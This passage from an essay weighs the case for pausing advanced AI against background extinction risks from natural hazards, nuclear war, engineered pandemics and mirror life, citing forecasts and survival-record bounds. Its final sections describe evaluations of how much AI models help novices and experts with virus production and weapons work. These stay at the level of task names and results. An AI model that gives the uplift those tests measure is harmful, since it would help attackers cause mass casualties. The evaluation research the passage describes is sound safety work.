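Continuing to build AI for particular jobs is another way to lose less by waiting. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence in AI. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties but not systems that have all three to a high degree. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very well but cannot run a company or plan a war.

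MIRI's agreement makes similar exceptions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among narrow uses that would remain legal, and inspectors could authorise special training runs for medicine or safety. During a pause, narrow AI could help with biodefence or with forecasting which new diseases are likely to spread. But people would go without general-purpose systems that could carry out whole research programmes on their own, and governments could ignore better forecasts of war. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, because one that designs vaccines may be able to help design a virus.

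A joint international project would still aim at general AI but would stop countries from racing to build it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that races might lose, provoke a war, or help build an AI that nobody can control. If the United States and China built AI together, neither would have to fear being overtaken, which would remove one reason for war.

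If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a joint international project would still have to find out, though it would have more time to do so. Each country would give up the chance of controlling the technology alone. Everyone would depend on the judgement of a single organisation, and whoever controlled it could become extremely powerful. The project would do little about natural pandemics or asteroids until it succeeded.

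### Protective technology first

Differential technological development reduces some background risks directly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". He wants people to concentrate on technologies that make humanity harder to harm. He worries that regulation is often too slow or has the wrong target, for example if it limits only the computing power used to train models when the power used to run them also matters. Liability rules and hardware controls seem better to him.

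Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a dangerous technology and its safeguards shows how much this could help. The hazard rate was A × x, where A was the dangerous technology, growing as (1 + t)^k, and x was the share of its danger that safeguards had yet to remove. If x falls as (1 + t)^(−m), cumulative risk comes to:

$$H = \int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-m}\,dt = \frac{1}{m-k-1} \quad \text{if } m > k+1$$

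If m is k + 1 or less, cumulative risk is infinite. They set m at 2. The table shows the chance of surviving forever if safeguards improve faster, with m at 3.

| Dangerous technology | Original safeguards (m = 2) | Faster safeguards (m = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen (k = 0) | 37% | 61% |
| Slow growth (k = 0.5) | 13.5% | 51% |
| Fast growth (k = 1.5) | 0% | 13.5% |

Improving the safeguards does more good than freezing the technology if growth is slow, but less if growth is fast. Doing both gives the best result.

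Scher and colleagues doubt that defence alone can cope with AI. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against in practice. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time. For instance, AI might learn to break into power stations before anyone has used it to secure them. Superintelligence could also invent weapons that nobody has thought to defend against. These are good reasons not to rely on protective technology alone, but a government could fund vaccines and disease monitoring as easily during a pause as during a race.

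Supporters of a ban can still favor other technologies. In *Are you anti-technology?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares support nuclear energy, research to make people more intelligent, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Their support does not establish how much protection people could build without advanced AI.

### What rivals would do during a pause

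The most common practical objection is that if one company or country stops, others will continue. A report described by Fudan University concludes that a company would achieve much less by pausing alone, since it would fall behind without making the world much safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

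Amodei opposes stopping altogether partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland proposes that the United States pause immediately to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This answers Amodei's objection fairly well for a pause shorter than America's lead, but a longer pause needs China's agreement. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which makes an agreement more plausible.

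A related worry is that a pause could shift development to less careful people. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that work might go underground, move to less cooperative countries, or become a military project under a national security exemption. Supporters of a pause reply that these are all cases of a failed pause. That is true, but anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail.

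For example, suppose that a careful company would launch AI with a 10% extinction risk. A successful pause would reduce this to 2%, but a failed one would leave a careless developer to launch first, with a 30% risk. Ignoring the background risk, the pause would need at least a 71% chance of success to be worth attempting.

Past treaties give mixed evidence about that chance. According to the annotations to Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure. On the other hand, AI chips pass through only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

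MIRI's plan relies on sanctions against countries that refuse to comply and allows cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort. The threat of force might make the pause hold, but it would also raise the risk of war. MIRI's researchers admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such an agreement today. They suggest smaller first steps, such as secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs.

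Countries could also prepare to slow AI development before deciding whether to do it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it "capability restraint". Having that ability has much smaller downsides than a pause, and it would be useful to Amodei as well as to people who want to stop now.

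### When to pause, and whether the pause would end

Pausing too early can make people less willing to pause again. If governments had paused AI development in 2023 and learned little, they might have concluded that pauses were pointless. Pausing later lets researchers study more capable models, which is why Amodei wants extra time now. But a later pause is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that once a company has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control its use as well as further training. More chips will also have spread, some perhaps to secret facilities. Since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, Scher and colleagues would rather stop too soon than too late.

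A temporary pause might also become permanent. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence have no deadline, and people could disagree for decades about whether scientists had reached a broad consensus. MIRI's agreement includes a review every three years and lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice. But the United States and China would both have to approve any fundamental change, so either could keep the ban in place. During the notice period, the other countries could act to prevent the departing country from building superintelligence.

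This matters because the background-risk objection applies most strongly to a permanent pause. At a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a pause meant to last ten years would carry almost ten times as much risk if it lasted a century. A fixed end date would prevent this, but it might force people to resume development before AI was safe.

### What happens to chips and algorithms in the meantime

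If companies kept buying chips or improving their algorithms during a pause, they could train a far more powerful model as soon as it ended. That jump might be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to learn from the models in between. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore favors delaying the use of new models and letting training continue.

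To avoid this, MIRI's plan would restrict chip production and some AI research as well as training. The restrictions on research are the most controversial part, but the plan would soon fail without them. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. A single breakthrough could shorten this further. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

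The research ban would have to cover new approaches to AI that need few chips, and inspectors would find these approaches much harder to detect. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That number might grow during a pause of several decades.

### The comparison with electricity

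Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology in general but make an exception for AI. One critic compares this to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most later inventions depended on it. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human workers would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. If these models are right, AI will eventually drive most technological progress, and a pause would stop most of that progress.

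People could keep using existing models during a pause on training more powerful ones. Businesses have barely begun to adapt these models to robots and factories, so growth could still speed up for several years. But limits on chips would also make training robots more expensive, and a long pause would eventually lead to far more lost growth than a short one.

The comparison with electricity is a good reason to keep a pause as short and narrow as possible. A ten-year pause in 1880 would have delayed electric light, refrigeration and much of modern medicine, and many people would have died because of it. But nobody had reason to think that electricity carried a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it had carried that risk, it would have been worth waiting ten years for research to make it safe.

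## How likely is extinction without advanced AI?

Anyone who judges by total extinction risk needs a rough estimate of the background risk. An AI that carried a 5% extinction risk but ended every other danger would make humanity more likely to survive if the background risk over the next century is 9%, but would make extinction fifty times as likely if it is 0.1%. The estimate matters less to others in the dispute. An absolutist who follows the no-creation rule would refuse to build the AI in either case, and Bostrom's argument for an early launch depends mainly on ordinary deaths.

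Many of the examples so far assume a background risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century. Most forecasters give much lower figures. Only the figure for natural hazards has much data behind it.

### Natural hazards and the survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate natural extinction risk from how long humanity has already survived. Their method covers every natural danger, including any that nobody has discovered, whereas adding up the probabilities of known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, might leave something out.

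Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt), as in Binder's model. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate were 1 in 87,000 a year, they would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Both limits would be lower if humanity's origin were dated earlier.

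| Start of the record | Length in years | Likely upper limit per year | Near-certain upper limit per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

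The true rate could be far below any of these limits. Even the likely limit in the top row allows only about a 0.1% chance of extinction per century, and the one in the bottom row allows about 0.01%.

The longer records need stronger assumptions. The Moroccan fossils have a more primitive braincase, so they may not belong to fully modern humans. Using the two-million-year record means assuming that our species faces about the same risk as its predecessors, and a genus can survive even when most of its species die out. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. That is above the 1-in-870,000 limit but far below the 1-in-87,000 limit. But humans live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, so they are probably harder to wipe out than a typical mammal.

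The known hazards are also rare enough to fit these limits. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the enormous lava flows associated with several mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. Supervolcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, according to one estimate, but they don't seem to threaten extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years was at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and archaeological sites in South Africa show that people thrived there before and after it.

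### Could the survival record be luck?

This method could underestimate the risk, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study its history. Even if the risk was high and our ancestors survived by extreme luck, the record would look just as reassuring.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by supposing that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step has the same chance of happening each year, the bias is small. Even if the step is extremely unlikely in any given year, the 1-in-87,000 limit loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, because a high extinction rate would leave little time for the step to happen. If species like ours usually died out within a thousand years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually early, and their scientists would find about a thousand years of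 history behind them instead of 200,000.

The method fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop and can never arrive early. Every species that developed science would then have survived that long, however high its extinction risk. An extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would fit the evidence, even though it would have given humanity only about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving this long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development evidently varied a lot.

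A more serious limitation is that the record covers only dangers that have not grown. Air travel can now spread a natural disease much further than before, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate ignores how natural hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. This is a good reason to expect more catastrophes than the record suggests, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people survived the same hazards for most of their history without power grids or supermarkets.

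### The chance of a nuclear war

The yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is the chance of a war that year multiplied by the chance that such a war would kill everyone. If those chances were 1% and 0.1%, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which makes the first probability hard to estimate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. They disagreed about which historical rate to start from. Some counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two nuclear attacks in 77 years, while others counted no catastrophes because neither bombing killed a large share of humanity.

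Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three", under which something that hasn't happened in n years probably has a yearly probability below 3/n. After 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which is too high to be very useful. Others looked at near misses. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, but nobody can check whether he was right.

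Later forecasts concern a smaller catastrophe. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, those are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives a preliminary figure of about 0.09%, from 117 experts and 43 superforecasters.

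The risk may have risen since then. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped deployed warheads at 1,550. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) warns of great-power uncertainty and a possible arms race.

Even excellent forecasters can disagree widely about the risk of nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon over the next month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

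### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median nuclear specialist gave 8%. For extinction caused by nuclear weapons, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the superforecasters' median was 0.074% and the specialists' was 0.55%. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that about 1 in 54 such catastrophes would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and about 1 in 15 according to the specialists.

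The two groups were therefore much closer on the chance of a catastrophic war than on the chance that it would kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this may reflect a disagreement about nuclear winter. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail far from the fighting.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people this way, and one between Russia and the United States more than five billion. Reisner and colleagues predict that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the effects would be milder.

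This dispute is unsettled. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, sets out scenarios of one to 2,000 detonations but does not model their effects. It found large gaps in the evidence, including what would burn in a modern city and how much of the smoke would rain out. It also criticises earlier studies for assuming that countries would use their whole arsenals, which it considers less likely than using about half. The study does not cover the effects of radioactive fallout.

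Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists broadly agree on what would happen if a lot of soot reached the stratosphere but disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. University researchers generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories generally do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgement. Some tournament forecasters instead suspected nuclear winter researchers of bias, because many of them have campaigned for arms control. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

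Even if five billion people died, about three billion would still be alive, some of them in places with a good chance of growing food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* reports that a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5°C, with modelled crop losses of 8% to 61%, depending on the scenario. New Zealand would still have harvests. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out that the long-term death toll would also depend on how well people adapted, for instance by switching to foods that need less sunlight.

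For nobody to survive, the cold would have to ruin harvests even on southern islands and last longer than the food people could store, catch or produce in other ways. Humanity could also die out if the survivors were too few or too scattered to sustain a population. *Is nuclear deterrence worth extinction risk?* cites estimates of the minimum viable population that range from 150 to 40,000 people. A second disaster could also kill those who survived the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers this more plausible than extinction from the war itself, though he thinks it would be hard for even several disasters together to kill everyone.

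But even if a nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction, the risk from nuclear war can still exceed the risk from natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity. If Kennedy's odds of war were right, the missile crisis would then have carried at least a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction. That is more than four times their highest upper limit on the yearly extinction risk from all natural hazards.

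### Natural pandemics

Infectious disease has killed a larger share of humanity than nuclear weapons have. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people in remote places, and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this on its own. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

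Humanity's long survival is also evidence that natural disease is unlikely to cause extinction, though modern travel makes that evidence less reliable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as their loosest limit on past risk allows, or 870 times as dangerous as their tightest.

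### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

Someone designing a pathogen could try to combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario in which a disease spreads to most of humanity before anyone has symptoms, and a "wildfire" scenario in which outbreaks stop the supply of food, water and power. An attacker could target crops instead of people.

Few people would want to cause human extinction, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except a few thousand of its own members. It tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve gas attacks. Advances in biology make dangerous work cheaper and easier, so a similar group might be able to do much more harm in future.

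Someone who wanted to kill everyone might not be able to, because a pathogen would still have to reach isolated people and spread despite attempts to contain it. Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett called the chance of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low" in 2017, without ruling it out. Thorstad thinks Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is too high.

Mirror life could also be dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same forms. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite ones. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They thought it likely that immune systems would fail to stop such bacteria and that natural predators would be unable to eat them.

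An ordinary human virus needs people to spread it, so people on an isolated island might escape it. Mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and infect plants and animals as well, which would make isolation much less useful. The biologists warned of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale". ÓhÉigeartaigh includes the warning in his 2025 review but gives no probability of extinction from mirror life. Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament came before the warning.

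### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimates use different definitions, so their totals are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | Method | What it measures | Total, including AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Survey of risk experts | Extinction before 2100 | 19% |
| Ord (2020) | One researcher's judgement | Existential catastrophe within about 100 years | 1 in 6 |
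| Superforecasters (2022, published 2023) | Tournament median | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 1% |
| Domain experts (2022, published 2023) | Tournament median | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 6% |
| ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) | Literature review | Extinction, with no single time limit | No estimate of his own |

Ord's definition is broader than extinction because it includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A plague that left ten million people permanently unable to rebuild civilisation would meet Ord's definition but not the tournament's. The tournament's definition is slightly broader than strict extinction because it includes a fall to a few thousand people, who might recover.

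Hadshar sets Ord's estimates beside the superforecasters' medians. The table adds Ord's figures for other human-made dangers.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
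| Climate change and other environmental damage | 0.2% | No figure |
| Other and unforeseen human-made dangers | 5.3% | No figure |
| Sum of the above | About 9% | About 0.09% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war. Almost all the hundredfold difference between their sums comes from engineered pandemics and dangers Ord groups as "other" or "unforeseen". The "other" and "unforeseen" groups make up more than half of his total without AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks technologies that don't exist yet may pose the greatest direct risk of extinction, but nobody can estimate that risk by studying how those technologies work.

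One weakness of the superforecasters' figure for engineered pandemics is that they didn't have months to debate the subject, as they did with nuclear war and AI. The organisers left it out of the main tournament because some of the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about it in a single survey afterwards.

### How far to trust the forecasters

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. The tournament was more careful than an ordinary survey because participants had to explain their reasoning and, on questions that won't resolve for decades, the organisers rewarded them for predicting what others would say. But a forecaster can predict other people's answers well and still be wrong about extinction.

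*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of debate, neither specialists nor superforecasters substantially changed the other group's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that each forecast partly reflected a general outlook on how dangerous the world is.

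In the online discussion of the results, one reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. The wording probably affects specialists less, but nobody knows how much less. Another reader noted that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously.

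By 2025, the organisers could check 38 of the shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI, but it is little evidence of whether they were wrong about plagues or nuclear war.

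### Estimates that already include AI

The totals of 19%, 1 in 6, 6% and 1% all include AI, so none of them is the background risk. More than half of Ord's 1 in 6 is risk from AI, though people sometimes quote the figure to show how dangerous the world already is. Using it to argue for building AI would treat the risk from AI as a reason to build it.

Subtracting the AI figure only partly solves the problem. For the superforecasters, 1% minus 0.38% leaves about 0.6%, nearly seven times the sum of the separate causes in the table. The difference may come from causes that the tournament didn't ask about. It may also mean nothing, because the medians of separately answered questions needn't add up. For the domain experts, subtracting the AI specialists' 3% from the 6% total leaves about 3%.

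The separate estimates for war and disease don't show the risk without AI either. Forecasters were predicting the actual future, in which AI might help someone design a pathogen or help doctors stop it. Deaths from an AI-designed plague could also be counted under either AI or disease. After the tournament, some participants estimated extinction risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster's figure for 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction risk without that assumption. There was no matching question about a future without such AI.

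The survival record avoids this problem, because our ancestors had no AI. But they had no nuclear weapons or gene synthesis either.

### A defensible range

A reasonable range for the chance of extinction by 2100 without advanced AI is about 0.1% to 3%. The lower end is roughly the sum of the superforecasters' separate estimates, and the upper end is the experts' total minus their estimate for AI. Ord's 9% is higher, but it includes catastrophes that people would survive. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the range is about 0.001% to 0.04% a year, so the earlier examples that used 0.1% a year probably overstate the danger of waiting.

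Natural hazards contribute very little to this range, and the evidence on them is good, but the rest of the range depends on judgement. A new kind of weapon could push the true figure above 3%, and the superforecasters' sum could be too high if some people would survive almost any war or plague.

The method that works well for natural hazards gives only a weak limit on the risk from newer ones, because we have lived with them for so short a time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and using that figure in the formula instead of 200,000 gives a likely upper limit on extinction risk of about 1 in 35 a year.

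## Would advanced AI reduce the other dangers?

If the background risk of extinction by 2100 is at most about 3%, that is the most AI could remove. Whether it would remove any depends partly on how advanced it is. A safe superintelligence might design a vaccine in an afternoon or find terms on which rival governments would disarm. But earlier, weaker systems can help attackers as well as defenders, and the race to build superintelligence could make governments more afraid of one another. A common guess is that AI will make pandemics and nuclear war more likely while companies are developing it, and much less likely once a safe superintelligence exists.

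Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI could increase other risks long before it reached human level. Toby Ord uses "risk factor" for something that makes another catastrophe more likely or harder to handle, even if it would not itself end humanity. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought that rivalry over AI between the United States and China could discourage cooperation, raise the chance of fighting and draw money away from other dangers. They accepted that AI could also help people respond to these dangers, and did not assess which effect was larger.

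A rough calculation shows how much the development period matters. Suppose the background risk is 0.04% a year, the top of the range in the previous section, which comes to 2.9% by 2100. Suppose also that developing a safe superintelligence takes ten years, that AI multiplies the other dangers by some factor during that time, and that the finished system then eliminates them. The table shows the highest extinction risk AI itself could pose without making extinction by 2100 more likely.

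| Effect of AI on other dangers for ten years | Highest AI risk that would not raise the total |
| --- | --- |
| Halves them | 2.7% |
| No change | 2.5% |
| Doubles them | 2.1% |
| Multiplies them by five | 1.0% |
| Multiplies them by eight | None |

All of these limits are far below the 10% chance of extinction from AI that many experts give. They would be higher over a longer period, since a safe superintelligence would keep protecting people after 2100. But if AI made the other dangers eight times as great for ten years, even a superintelligence certain to be safe would arrive too late to offset the added risk this century.

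### Asteroids and volcanoes

People can already change an asteroid's orbit without advanced AI. On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the length of that orbit by at least 73 seconds. The crash shortened it by 32 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes (NASA, 2022).

But Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide. An asteroid five kilometres wide would have roughly 30,000 times its volume, so the same spacecraft would hardly move it. Deflecting it would take a much more powerful push, and preferably decades of warning.

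AI could help astronomers find asteroids in telescope images and predict how an asteroid would respond to an impact. The response depends on what the asteroid is made of, because the debris that flies off gives it an extra push. In 2022, NASA still needed to know more about the surface and strength of the asteroid Dimorphos to understand this recoil. It expected a European mission, Hera, to measure the asteroid's mass and study the crater about four years later. An AI could analyse those measurements, but a spacecraft would still have to collect them.

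A superintelligence might also find a way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, which nobody can do today. But natural hazards pose so little extinction risk that removing them all would barely change the total. At a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, their chance of causing extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 12,000. An AI that ended natural hazards and did nothing else would reduce the total risk only if its own chance of causing extinction over that period were lower than that.

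### Vaccines and biological weapons

Biology is a harder case because the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that found several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers tests of one life-sciences model for both medicinal chemistry and biological risk.

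AI could help people notice outbreaks sooner, design vaccines and find drugs, but design is often a small part of the work. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after months of trials. Faster design could have saved at most two days. To save months, AI would have to speed up trials and manufacturing, or help people prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak.

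Attackers don't need a regulator's approval, but they have to carry out difficult laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do this work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that researchers commonly use to deliver genes into cells.

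Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody received scientific instruction, and the companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

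Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and at almost every intermediate step, more of its members got that far. But the AI group also had trouble with the models' mistakes, including wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

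The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and so few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

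The participants were also beginners, who may not notice when a model is wrong. A trained biologist could catch the mistakes and might gain more. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which the organisers supplied, and combine the tasks into one project, which the participants never had to do.

### What newer models can do

AI has improved a great deal since that trial. Anthropic sorts biological and chemical risk into two levels. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher level, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, but concluded "with some uncertainty" that it fell short of CB-2.

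Anthropic had already found this judgement difficult in June, when it wrote that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, discusses how heavily the tests for the higher level depend on human experts.

By November, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.2 in exercises with teams of experts (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the higher level, though he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it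 happened.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's biological and chemical abilities as High, one level below Critical, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model far exceeded the median expert on tests of biological knowledge, but did not find a distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models.

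None of these results is an estimate of extinction risk. A known weapon could kill a great many people without coming close to killing everyone, so the higher level matters more here. Someone trying to cause extinction would probably need a pathogen worse than any that exists, and an AI that could replace rare experts would make it possible for more people to create one.

Some people are evidently trying to misuse AI in this field. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI That Could Have Supported* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped activity that could have supported biological weapons. Developers can favour defenders by giving them better access. Anthropic, for example, gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. A vetted vaccine laboratory can then use abilities that are unavailable to others, but it loses this advantage if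 somebody steals the model or releases an equally capable one for anyone to download.

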